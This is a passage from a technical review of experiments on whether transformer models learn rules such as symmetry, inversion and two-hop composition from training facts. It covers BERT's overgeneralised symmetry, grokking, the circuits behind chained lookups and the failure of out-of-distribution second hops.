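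Even then, the model probably did not learn what "not" means. The researchers added facts about attributes that have no opposite, and tested the model on them with "not" inserted or removed. For 38% of these facts, the model predicted both the fact and its negation. They conclude that the model learned which attributes occur together as opposites, but not a general concept of negation.

Composition, the only two-hop rule in the study, failed at every depth from one to twelve layers, and longer training didn't help. Results improved when Kassner and colleagues gave the text a richer structure. They sorted the entities into groups of ten, added facts stating which entities belonged together, and made every relation hold between whole groups. For example, all planes are faster than all cars, and all cars are faster than all bikes. The score on withheld conclusions then peaked at 76%.

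They take this as evidence that BERT can learn two-hop rules in a rich enough context. However, the model may not have chained any facts. Three groups of ten give 100 conclusions linking a plane to a bike, and the training text states about 90 of them. If it states that a plane is faster than nine of the bikes, and that the tenth bike belongs with those nine, the model can supply the missing conclusion without using the cars. The result shows that group structure helps a model complete a pattern, which is weaker than showing that it combined two facts. Wang and colleagues later found better evidence of chaining, but only after very long training.

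### Why 98% for symmetry was misleading

The symmetry test covered only the symmetric relations, which made up half of the total. The other half linked entities at random. When Kassner and colleagues asked the model about facts from one of these random relations in reverse, it swapped the entities in close to 100% of cases. It had learned to treat every relation as symmetric. In a family database, this would be like seeing that Ruth's spouse is Paul and Paul's spouse is Ruth, then concluding from "Paul's son is Karl" that Karl's son is Paul.

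Learning a rule includes learning its scope, the set of relations or entities it applies to. A model that reverses every relation scores 100% on symmetric relations and 0% on the rest. On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 50%, no better than guessing at random whether each relation is symmetric.

Kassner and colleagues concede that their test was unfair, because nothing in the text showed that some relations are not symmetric. They therefore added an equal number of new relations whose facts form chains of $(e, r, f)$ and $(f, r, g)$, where $g$ is never $e$. For example, Paul's son is Karl, and Karl's son is someone other than Paul. The model memorised these facts but recognised only 14.85% of the withheld cases as non-symmetric, and still applied symmetry to the rest.

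Inversion had the same problem. From "Ruth's husband is Paul", the model might correctly infer that Paul's wife is Ruth, but also that Paul's husband is Ruth and that Ruth's wife is Paul. When the researchers added evidence against symmetry here, the score on withheld inverses fell from 87% to 17%. This drop is harder to interpret because, as they describe the added facts, each gives an entity a second object for a relation that already has one. A memorised answer then competes with the inferred one, so some of the drop may come from that competition rather than from the model never having properly learned the rule.

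Masked training may explain why models so easily apply symmetry too widely, though the study didn't test this. Hiding $e$ in "$e\ r\ f$" already trains the model to predict $e$ from $f$ and $r$. To answer the reversed question, the model only has to ignore which side the blank is on, and the examples of symmetry reward it for doing so. Treating some relations differently requires the model to learn more, and this wouldn't improve its predictions on the original corpus.

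A human learner would probably make the opposite mistake. Kassner and colleagues point out that nearly all English verb classes are asymmetric, so people assume a relation is one-way unless they see evidence that it isn't. They also caution that the finding may not hold for training sets with millions of occurrences of each relation.

Models trained on ordinary text made related errors. They tended to complete "high is the same as" with "low", which suggests that they associate opposites without distinguishing between "same" and "opposite". When comparing the sizes of two countries in both directions, the models gave consistent answers 54 times and inconsistent answers 99 times. For instance, a model would answer both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil.

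A rule can also have exceptions, like birds that don't fly. In a separate test, Kassner and colleagues sorted entities into groups of 250 that shared most of their attributes, and gave some members exceptions. They used a one-layer BERT too small to store every fact individually. With each fact stated once, the model recalled the group's shared attributes perfectly and the exceptions about 80% of the time. With ten copies of each exception, it recalled all the exceptions, but accuracy on the shared attributes fell to about 90%. The test covered only facts in the training text, so it measured memory, not inference.

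Many later experiments don't test whether models apply rules too widely. In Zhu and colleagues' database, every relation between two people is either symmetric or has an inverse, and the only relation without such a rule links people to jobs. High scores on withheld conclusions therefore can't show whether a model would also reverse a relation like "admires". A better test would include conclusions that seem to follow but don't.

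### Training on which relations are symmetric

In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) test symmetric and antisymmetric relations together. They took 14 relations from Wikidata and built 400,000 pairs of sentences in which the second swaps the subject and object of the first. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from or contradicts the first. For example, if a station is part of Singapore's light rail network, the network can't be part of the station, but if one country borders another, the second also borders the first.

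RoBERTa-Large, a close relative of BERT, scored 48.3% before any training on the task, and a version already trained on general inference scored 51.2%. Both scores are close to the 50% expected by chance. Since the prompt includes the first sentence, the models failed to judge the inference even though they didn't have to recall the premise.

Their remedy addresses a limitation of the usual similarity measures. The cosine between two sentence representations is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish a one-way relation from a symmetric one. Yuan and Vlachos first transform the representation of the first sentence with a vector for the label ("follows" or "contradicts"), then compare the result with the second:

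$$d_l(p,h) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot (p \circ l)}{|h|\,|p \circ l|}.$$

Here $p$ and $h$ are the two sentences and $l$ is the label. The idea comes from RotatE, an earlier method that represents each relation in a database as a rotation. Applying a symmetric relation twice should lead back to the start, so a half turn can represent one but a quarter turn can't.

After retraining with this measure, the model scored 100% on the test with as few as 48 examples. Replacing the entity names with code numbers made no difference. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100%, but needed 336 examples and caused a larger drop on a general inference test (11.2%, compared with 5.8%).

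So the boundary is easy to learn from labelled examples. But with only 14 relations and a few training examples of each, the model can succeed by memorising which relation phrases belong to which kind. It doesn't have to infer from the pattern of facts whether a new relation is symmetric, which Kassner and colleagues' model failed to do. Yuan and Vlachos think the problem is far from solved, because their automatically generated sentences vary so little.

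Newer models still handle direction unevenly. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave five open models sentences such as one about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and asked for the relation from one person to the other. The options were the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. On one of their two datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25% in one direction and 67% in the other. (The score is an average over relations that combines precision and recall.)

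Some of this may be confusion about the question. The benchmark counts "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, but "father" is also a natural answer, since Niels is Aage's father. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3% in both directions, far worse than random choice, which suggests that it consistently read the question in reverse. Adding definitions of the relations raised one of those scores to 70%. The results are therefore better evidence that models are sensitive to how a question expresses direction than that they can't tell a father from a child.

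### Valid and spurious implications

A model can also infer one attribute from another when there is no good reason to connect them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same process produces both these inferences and valid ones. If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it infers that Raul speaks French. If it instead learns that the people in Paris code in Java, it infers that Raul does too.

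To test this, they fine-tuned five language models on 100 invented people. Each experiment paired five facts with five implications and assigned 20 people to each pair. The text stated the fact for everyone, but the implication for only four of each 20. The models then ranked the ten possible answers for the remaining 16. The table gives the average number of wrong answers ranked above the right one, so 0 is perfect.

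| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

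A random ranking of ten answers would average 4.5. For example, a model that knew only that the answer was a colour, and guessed among the five colours, would average 2.0. Seventeen of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairings were better than 2.0, some of them only slightly. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test result, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. Still, four worked examples were often enough for a model to apply an arbitrary association to new people. The effect also appeared in a larger experiment with 500 real people, where the researchers paired birthplaces with sports at random.

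The comparison is less clean for real languages, because the models had already learned in pretraining that Parisians speak French. They might have made that inference without any worked examples.

Their theory explains how so few examples can suffice by comparing two versions of a one-layer attention model. One version keeps two weight matrices separate and multiplies them, as real transformers do, while the other merges them into a single matrix. Both can represent exactly the same answers. In an experiment with 80 people and one worked example for each of 20 pairs, both fitted the training text perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices got the withheld implications right.

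The difference lies in which solution training favours. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the text says that Alice speaks French but doesn't mention Raul's language. In a simplified table with rows for Alice and Raul and columns for Paris and French, $x$ is the unstated score:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training the merged table favours a small sum of squared entries, $3 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model infers nothing about Raul. Training separate matrices favours a small nuclear norm, which is smallest at $x = 1$, as in the toy table for Ma and colleagues' identity bridge. At $x = 1$, Raul's row is the same as Alice's, including the entry for French.

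For the full model, Huang and colleagues prove that the score of the correct implication exceeds that of any other answer by at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\, 1\right),$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of people per pair with a stated implication and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number without one. On the same scale, every stated fact has a margin of at least 1. With four worked examples and 16 other people, the guaranteed margin is 0.5, and even one worked example makes it positive. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the fact causes the implication, so the model infers "codes in Java" as readily as "speaks French". The proof assumes that attention is fixed and that there is a single layer, and the experiments didn't check whether the large models work the same way internally.

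This mechanism relies on many people sharing an attribute. Everyone in Paris can have a similar row, but each married couple is unique, so Ruth belongs to no group that shares the answer "Paul". That would help explain why a few examples can teach an implication while tens of thousands may fail to teach an inverse. It also fits BERT's improvement on negation when there were fewer attributes.

"Hallucination" is a questionable name for the arbitrary cases, though. In the invented database, everyone with the same country uses the same programming language, so the model's inference is correct by the rules of that database. It looks like a mistake only to someone who knows that countries don't determine programming languages. BERT's reversal of random relations is a different kind of error, because no rule in the database supports it. Huang and colleagues show that models readily pick up a regularity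 from a few cases, but this doesn't establish whether models would limit it after seeing counterexamples, such as a few Parisians who code in Python.

### Inference from 46 million facts

A larger database might help, since it contains more examples of each rule and more relations that break it. After training T5 and LLaMA-2 models on Wikidata, He and colleagues tested this. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 82% on recalling stated facts. The inference tests covered seven pairs of relations, including "father" and "child" as well as two symmetric relations, and eight two-hop rules, such as inferring a country of birth from a place of birth.

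Recall of the original facts kept improving during training, but the models barely improved on the missing inverses. The reversal curse would explain this, since the models were trained only to produce the object. The test may also have been too strict. He and colleagues kept just one object for each subject and relation, even where Wikidata listed several. A question about what France contains has thousands of right answers, but the test accepted only one, and the model may have learned a different one in training.

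The models did improve on the two-hop rules as they memorised more facts, but only up to a point. This is the opposite of Kassner and colleagues' results, where inversion was far easier than composition. But for six of the eight rules here, the answer is a country or a language, which a model can often guess from other facts about the person or book. For the other two, the answer is a grandparent, and the scoring gave partial credit for matching words, so a correct surname alone would have earned some credit.

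He and colleagues also tested the models on 350 real facts missing from Wikidata, such as the location of Tidö Castle's headquarters. Training on the database helped a little, but the gain didn't grow as the models memorised more. The LLaMA-2 models did worse than the smaller T5 models.

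## Two-hop consequences learned from worked examples

In the two-hop tests described so far, a model could often get the answer from other patterns in the data. A clearer test needs facts with no pattern among them. Wang and colleagues built a database of such facts and trained a small transformer on it for far longer than it took to fit the text, and the model learned to chain facts.

### The composition experiment

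The database has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, each with a different relation and a random entity as its object, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. Knowing some of an entity's facts does not help guess the others, and a random guess is right about once in 2,000 tries.

Wang and colleagues randomly divided the facts into two sets. The 38,000 in-distribution (ID) facts, 95% of the total, can be links in the two-hop chains of the training text. The other 2,000, the out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, appear in the text only on their own. In the family example, a chain is the input "Ruth, husband, son", for which the model has to predict "Karl". Paul, the bridge entity, does not appear in either. Every entity and relation is a single token, and the model trains only on the final answer.

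An ID fact that ends at Paul can continue with any ID fact that starts at Paul. There are 19 of those on average, so the ID facts yield about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 chains. The training text contains all the atomic facts and a random portion of these chains. The ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\text{two-hop chains in the training text}}{\text{ID facts}}$$

measures how many worked examples the model gets. In the main run $\phi$ was 7.2, which means 273,600 chains, or 38% of the total. The test uses ID chains that the text omits.

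The eight-layer model fitted the training text after about 14,000 steps, with over 99% accuracy on both facts and chains. At 512 examples per step, that is about 23 passes through the text. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen ID chains was at most 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on the unseen ID chains rose to nearly 100% after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes. Accuracy on chains of OOD facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

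Larger models needed fewer steps but behaved the same way. Giving the entities two-token names, with many entities sharing a first or last name, delayed the generalisation without preventing it.

### Two lookups in sequence

A circuit is the set of internal states and connections that carry out a particular computation. After grokking, the circuit for "Ruth, husband, son" works as follows:

1. The lower layers, up to layer 5, look up Ruth's husband and put Paul into the state above "husband".
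2. Meanwhile, the state above "son" keeps the relation "son" without using it yet.
3. The upper layers combine Paul with "son", look up Paul's son and put Karl into the final state.

Wang and colleagues located these stages with 300 training chains from a run with $\phi = 9$. They patched the states in layers 1 to 7 one at a time and discarded those with little influence, such as the one above "Ruth" in layer 5. They then used the logit lens to identify what the remaining states contained. Changing "Ruth" or "husband" had no effect on the layer-5 state above "son", so the model had not yet combined the first fact with the second relation there.

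As the first section noted, the bridge entity was readable from the model's states before the answer depended much on it. The two-hop question starts with "Ruth, husband", and so does the stated fact "Ruth, husband, Paul". Because the model reads from left to right, its states above these two words are identical in both cases, and it has to predict Paul at that point to get the stated fact right. A readable bridge entity may therefore show only that the model knows the first fact.

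As the answer came to depend on the state at "husband", the relation "son" also became easier to read from the layer-5 state at "son". This makes sense if the model previously used all three words together to retrieve a memorised answer, but now uses the second relation only after retrieving the bridge entity. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second lookup is what forms during grokking.

Their patching shows that a state matters, but not that it carries Paul, since inserting a different state could change the answer just by disrupting the computation. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) reproduced the grokking result and used a stricter test. They took a state like the one above "husband" in "Ruth, husband, son" and inserted it into an unrelated question, such as "Nora, brother, employer". They counted the test as a success only if the answer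 became Paul's employer, as it should if the state carries Paul.

While the model was still memorising, the insertion test almost never succeeded, although the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity in 92.1% of cases. After generalisation, the test did succeed, mainly in the middle layers above the first relation. The logit lens then gave the correct bridge entity in 98.8% of cases, so the model's use of the state had changed far more than the entity's readability.

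### Why the model gives up a solution that works

After 14,000 steps the model answers its training questions almost perfectly, so it isn't obvious why its method would change. Wang and colleagues explain the change by comparing the complexity of the two solutions, which they estimate by counting the facts each has to store.

A model that memorises everything stores 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 chains, 313,600 items in total. The two-stage solution stores the 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of every fact that appears as a second hop. That is at most 80,000 items. The second copy is necessary because information passes through each layer only once. By the time the model has retrieved Paul, the computation has already passed the lower layers, where the first copy of the fact about his son is stored.

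Weight decay turns this difference in cost into a reason to switch. It adds a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises roughly

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,|w|^2,$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $w$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both solutions bring $L$ close to zero, so the penalty favours whichever needs less weight, presumably the one that stores fewer items. Wang and colleagues also point to gradient descent's own bias towards simpler solutions. As their explanation predicts, grokking came sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker weight decay. A survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, lists smaller starting weights as another condition that favours rule-like solutions.

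The ratio $\phi$ matters because every extra chain adds to the cost of memorising, while the cost of the two-stage solution has a ceiling.

| Ratio $\phi$ | Items to memorise | Items for two lookups, at most | Memorising costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,200 | 80,000 | 3.1 times as much |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 3.9 times as much |
| 9.0 | 382,000 | 80,000 | 4.8 times as much |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9.1 times as much |

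Higher ratios made the model generalise faster. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on unseen chains before it had finished fitting the training text. But that text contained about 95% of all possible ID chains, so few were left to infer.

The amount of data has no such effect if the ratio stays the same. With 4,000 entities and $\phi = 7.2$, memorising takes 627,200 items and two lookups take at most 160,000, so memorising still takes at least 3.9 times as many. Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities while keeping the ratio at 9, and found that the delay between fitting the text and generalising stayed about the same. They argue that grokking depends on the mix of facts and chains, not on a critical amount of data as earlier work had proposed.

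They measured this delay in passes through the text. A larger text takes more steps per pass, so a larger database still needs more computation. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained the same kind of model for the same number of steps on databases of 2,000 and 200 entities. The model generalised much sooner on the smaller database. They attribute this to its density, since each entity in it has all 20 relations, while each entity in the larger database has only 20 of 200. But the model also went through the smaller text many more times, which complicates the comparison.

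In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) found that larger databases can require more examples per fact when they grow differently from the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In their task, each hop combines two tokens, so a vocabulary of $n$ tokens allows $n^2$ facts per hop. The number of examples needed for perfect accuracy on unseen ID chains grows as $n$ to a power between 2 and 2.5. At a power of 2, the number of examples per fact would stay constant, as it did for Wang and colleagues. At 2.5, doubling $n$ would quadruple the facts but require 5.7 times as many examples.

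### Ratios in real text, and models that stay stuck

Real text may contain too few worked examples for models to switch from memorising chains to doing two lookups. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on real facts. At that ratio, Wang and colleagues' database would have 19,000 training chains. Memorising would require storing 59,000 items, and two lookups would require about 55,000, since around 15,000 different facts would appear as second hops, so a model would gain almost nothing by switching. Abramov and colleagues (2025) raised the ratio of the real collection to 6.25 by adding facts and chains, after which their model generalised to unseen ID chains.

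*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also interprets Wang and colleagues' results as a threshold, with grokking only above a ratio of about 5.4. The efficiency argument doesn't predict a sharp threshold there, because memorising is already only a third as efficient at that point. Zhang and Chen found that ID accuracy rose when they increased the number of chains per fact from two to four, which also suggests a gradual effect.

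Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested the argument about storage without looking at internal states. Earlier work had found that a transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. If so, the largest set of two-hop questions a model of a given size can answer indicates how much it has to store. They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 random relations to other people and four properties such as a birth city. This gives 21 facts and 17 × 21 = 357 two-hop questions per person. For each person, a model could store all 357 answers, two copies of the 21 facts (42 in total), or just one copy if it could use that copy for both hops.

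The measurements fitted two stored copies best. When the models wrote out the intermediate person before answering, the storage they needed approached that of a single copy. The evidence is indirect, and Johnston and colleagues don't consider it conclusive, partly because their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. Their supervised probes also failed to distinguish models that composed facts from models that memorised answers.

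Johnston and colleagues also found that some small models never switched to the more compact solution, even though it would have fit within them. With four relations instead of 17, each person has eight facts and 32 two-hop questions, so memorising the answers takes only twice as much capacity as storing two copies of the facts. The training text contained ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. The models memorised two-hop answers until they ran out of capacity, and never properly learned the single facts. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the models were trapped, since learning those facts would have meant forgetting answers that were already reducing the error.

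### Grokking without the circuit, and the circuit without grokking

According to Pan and colleagues, the field's view is that multi-hop reasoning emerges through grokking. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that delayed generalisation and the circuit can each occur without the other.

They used the same kind of database with a ratio of 18, but a different network that reuses one set of weights at several depths. This network can use a fact stored once in either hop, so it can eventually answer questions that chain OOD facts, and they measured grokking on those questions. With the ordinary training text, the model fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. After another 200,000 steps, it consistently produced the right bridge entity in its middle layers for OOD chains, but its answers only became reliable after a million steps.

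The group then added training chains that paired each OOD fact from the test with an ID fact, keeping the OOD fact in the same position as in the test. The model did not train on the test chains. Within 300,000 steps, whenever the model answered an OOD chain correctly, the bridge entity could be read from its middle layers. It had reached the same solution as the grokked model without the long delay. On this view, prolonged training compensates for a lack of worked examples.

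In another run, they added chains that used the OOD facts only in the second position. Accuracy rose long after the model had fitted the text, as in grokking, but they could not read the bridge entity from the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking".

To see whether the difference mattered, they taught the models 2,000 new facts alongside 8,000 old ones and the chains those old facts form. The models that had developed the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first hop of a chain but not as the second, even though they found the right bridge entity. The "fake grokked" model learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

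The first result is convincing, and it agrees with Wang and colleagues' run at a ratio of 18, where generalisation came before the model had fitted the text. It also doesn't contradict their finding that the bridge state had little effect early on, which came from a run at a ratio of 9, where memorising is a more competitive solution. The second result is weaker because the logit lens can only find a bridge entity in a form that the output layer can decode, and a model might represent Paul in another form. The failure on new facts is better evidence that the "fake grokked" model works differently. He, Zhang and colleagues caution that they tried only a few ways of adding chains and that their results may not extend to ordinary transformers.

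### Longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how many worked examples longer chains require. They arranged 500 invented people in five levels of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", each leading to a random person one level up. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on all the facts and on a sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" All the questions start with someone in the bottom level. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that led to over 80% accuracy on unseen questions.

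| Hops | Possible questions | Questions in training | Share | Questions per fact used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 33 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 250 |

The training set has to be ten times larger for each additional hop. On a smaller database, with 250 people and ten relations, the training set sizes were 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions for two, three and four hops. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, although they tested only three chain lengths and didn't look for the smallest sufficient set at two hops. The required share of the possible questions falls as hops are added. With four hops, a model can infer seven answers for every one in its training text.

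The number of questions needed depends more on the number of possible relation combinations than on the length of the chain. When the group allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains. This restriction reduced the combinations for each person from 160,000 to 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 400, the same number as with two hops.

Training order also makes a large difference. A model trained first on 32,000 two-hop questions and then on 100,000 three-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model building one lookup at a time. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 or using larger models (up to 770 million parameters) did not remove the growth in required data.

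Some of the training sets that seemed too small might have been large enough with longer training. Yao and colleagues stopped after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the hardest task, whereas Wang and colleagues' main run took around 700,000 steps to generalise.

Internally, the model finds the people in a chain one after another. In the four-hop model, changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. These lookups all happen at the last token because the relations come before the person in the English question, so the model can't start the lookups at the relation words. Longer chains also require more layers. On the smaller database, a three-layer model scored 96% on two-hop questions but only 38% on four-hop questions, while a five-layer model reached 95% on four-hop questions.

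Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. If the model's attention doesn't depend on which person the question names, then for some sets of relations

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ the number of hops, $p$ the bits of precision, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore shows that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops, but it has no practical force at four hops, where the evidence comes from the experiments.

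### What the worked examples contribute

Stating the premises is not enough to teach composition. Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop chains from their training text but kept every fact, stating each both in the usual way and in the position it would have as a second hop. The model failed even on in-distribution chains.

When the text does contain chains, they help the model a lot with each test question. For an unseen chain such as "Ruth, husband, son", Wang and colleagues' main run had on average about seven other chains starting with "Ruth, husband" and about seven whose second hop was the fact about Paul's son. The marriage experiments in the previous sections were harder in this respect because their worked examples involved other couples.

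Ye and colleagues trained a model on two-hop chains alone, without atomic facts, and it still learned to answer unseen in-distribution chains, though later in training. The training text never states facts such as "Ruth's husband is Paul", so the model can't be deducing the answers from stated premises.

Chang and colleagues offer an explanation for this, which they call pattern matching. Suppose that whenever the training text continues "Ruth's husband" and "Karl's father" in the same way, both lead to the same answer. A model can then treat the two phrases as interchangeable, so if the text gives the employer of Karl's father, the model can infer the employer of Ruth's husband. In their experiments, models got unseen chains right sooner when there was more of this shared evidence, and a single shared continuation was usually not enough.

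The ratio also matters because more worked examples provide better evidence about which routes are equivalent, as well as making memorisation more demanding. In Wang and colleagues' database, any two routes to Paul share fewer than three continuations on average at a ratio of 7.2, but about 17 at a ratio of 18.

The model infers facts that its training text never states. In the main run, about 448,000 ID chains were missing from the text, and by the end the model answered nearly all the tested ones correctly. It did so by extending a rule already applied many times in the text to the same facts. The model may be looking up two facts in turn or substituting equivalent routes. Both methods give the same answers on ID chains, so accuracy alone can't show which one it uses.

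## Two-hop consequences of facts never seen in a chain

Wang and colleagues' model learned to chain in-distribution (ID) facts, which appear in the training data both alone and in chains. Even after 2 million training steps, it could not chain two out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, which appear only alone. Later experiments tested the two positions in the chain separately and showed that only one causes the failure.

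### Four kinds of chain

Suppose the training text states four facts involving Paul, two of them ID and two OOD:

- Ruth's husband is Paul (ID).
- Lena's boss is Paul (OOD).
- Paul's son is Karl (ID).
- Paul's doctor is Vera (OOD).

These facts combine into four chains, all with Paul as the bridge entity and none in the training text. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the same kind of database for 3.5 million steps. The last column gives the model's approximate accuracy on each kind of chain.

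| First fact | Second fact | Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | Ruth, husband, son | Karl | 100% |
| OOD | ID | Lena, boss, son | Karl | over 80% |
| ID | OOD | Ruth, husband, doctor | Vera | 0% |
| OOD | OOD | Lena, boss, doctor | Vera | 0% |

Ye and colleagues had reported this asymmetry in 2025. Their model learned to answer chains that start with an OOD fact long after it had generalised to unseen ID chains. Wang and colleagues could not have seen this last phase because their OOD test contained only chains of two OOD facts.

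The pattern also holds for three-hop chains. Of the seven kinds that contain at least one OOD fact, Ye and colleagues' model improved substantially only on the kind where the first fact was OOD and the other two were not. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also learned to use OOD facts as first hops, although its accuracy fluctuated a lot.

A model can learn a fact, and train on many chains that include it, but still be unable to use it as a second hop. Ye and colleagues showed this by taking some ID facts and removing only the training chains that used them as second hops. In the family example, the text would still state that Paul's son is Karl and use this fact in chains such as "Paul, son, employer", but not in chains such as "Nora, brother, son". The model then failed on test chains that needed these facts as second hops, while its accuracy on other chains didn't change. This suggests that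 models don't fail on OOD facts just because those facts appear less often in the text and are learned less well.

### How an OOD first hop comes to work

When a model learns the single fact "Lena, boss, Paul", it learns to put Paul into the state above "boss". It does the same when it reads the question "Lena, boss, son", which starts with the same two words. The upper layers must then look up Paul's son, which they learned to do in chains such as "Ruth, husband, son". This works for Lena only if "Lena, boss" produces a state for Paul similar enough to the one that "Ruth, husband" produces.

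Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by patching. In the family example, they would run a training chain such as "Nora, brother, son", where Nora's brother is Paul, and replace the layer-5 state above "brother" with the one from "Lena, boss". If the model still answers "Karl", the two states are interchangeable. To rule out other sources of the answer, they also took the state above "son" from a chain with a different answer. As another control, they replaced the state for Paul with random noise, which lowered accuracy.

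Early in training, few of these replacements worked. States from ID facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer unseen ID chains. States from OOD facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on chains that start with an OOD fact.

As with ID facts, the bridge entity was readable before the model could use it. Ye and colleagues applied the logit lens to states from OOD facts when the model could answer ID chains but not yet chains with an OOD first hop. The lens gave the correct bridge entity in 81.3% of cases, and in 98.6% when the remaining layers processed the state first. The model still lacked a common form for Paul across contexts. The cosine similarity between OOD and ID states for the same entity rose in step with accuracy.

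Ye and colleagues think that ID facts about the same bridge entity cause the OOD states to take this common form. When they reduced the share of ID facts to 80%, the model still learned to use OOD facts as first hops, but at 50% and 30% it did not, even though the number of chains per ID fact stayed the same. It also did not learn this when they removed all the standalone ID facts and kept only the chains and the OOD facts.

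They call the model's success with OOD first hops "illusory" because it depends on this alignment and doesn't show that the model has extended the two-step rule to OOD facts. That seems too strong, since the patching results suggest that the model does find Lena's boss and then use him to find the son, as the rule requires. But the ability depends on the surrounding data, and a model trained on text where most facts appear in isolation may never acquire it.

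### Why an OOD second hop fails

When the model learns "Paul, doctor, Vera" as a single fact, it can see both Paul and "doctor" from the start:

1. The lower layers combine Paul with "doctor" and retrieve Vera.
2. The upper layers pass Vera on to the output.

In the question "Ruth, husband, doctor", Paul is not in the input, so the order of events is different:

1. The lower layers retrieve Paul from "Ruth, husband". He is available by about layer 5.
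2. By then the computation has already passed the layers that store the fact about Paul's doctor.
3. The upper layers receive Paul and "doctor", but they have no fact that connects them to Vera.

For ID facts, the training chains forced the model to store a second copy in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing in the training text encourages this for OOD facts. They also confirmed that, in the chains the model gets wrong, the layer-5 states still contain the right bridge entity and the second relation, so only the second lookup is missing.

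Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a model to compare two entities, such as which of two people is younger, with each person's age given as a separate fact. This also requires combining two facts, but the model can look up both ages at the same time because neither lookup depends on the other. It stored the ages only in the lower layers, and after long training it could compare entities using OOD facts too. Transformers can therefore combine facts they have only seen in isolation, but they have difficulty when one lookup depends on the result of the other.

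Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested what the upper layers do with a single fact. They took the state above the relation in layer $\ell$, written $h^{\ell}$, and looked for a table of numbers $W$ that would predict the final state at the same place:

$$h^{\text{final}} \approx W h^{\ell}.$$

For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards. Presumably the state at "doctor" already encodes Vera by that layer, and the later layers only convert this encoding into an output. For two-hop chains, the prediction from layer 5 was much worse and improved gradually over the next layers.

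The group concludes that the upper layers perform a nearly linear mapping on single facts but a non-linear operation on chains. The test doesn't quite show that the operation on chains is non-linear. In a chain, the layer-5 state above "son" contains the relation but not Paul, who is in the state above "husband", so no formula, linear or not, could predict Karl from the state above "son" alone. The poor fit does show that the upper layers still have to fetch something from another position, which is enough for the argument.

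They also tested this more directly by preventing the last position from attending to the position before it, in three consecutive layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the lower layers reduced accuracy most, and blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For chains, blocking the lower layers had almost no effect, but blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. So the model looks up a single fact in the early layers and does the second lookup of a chain in later ones.

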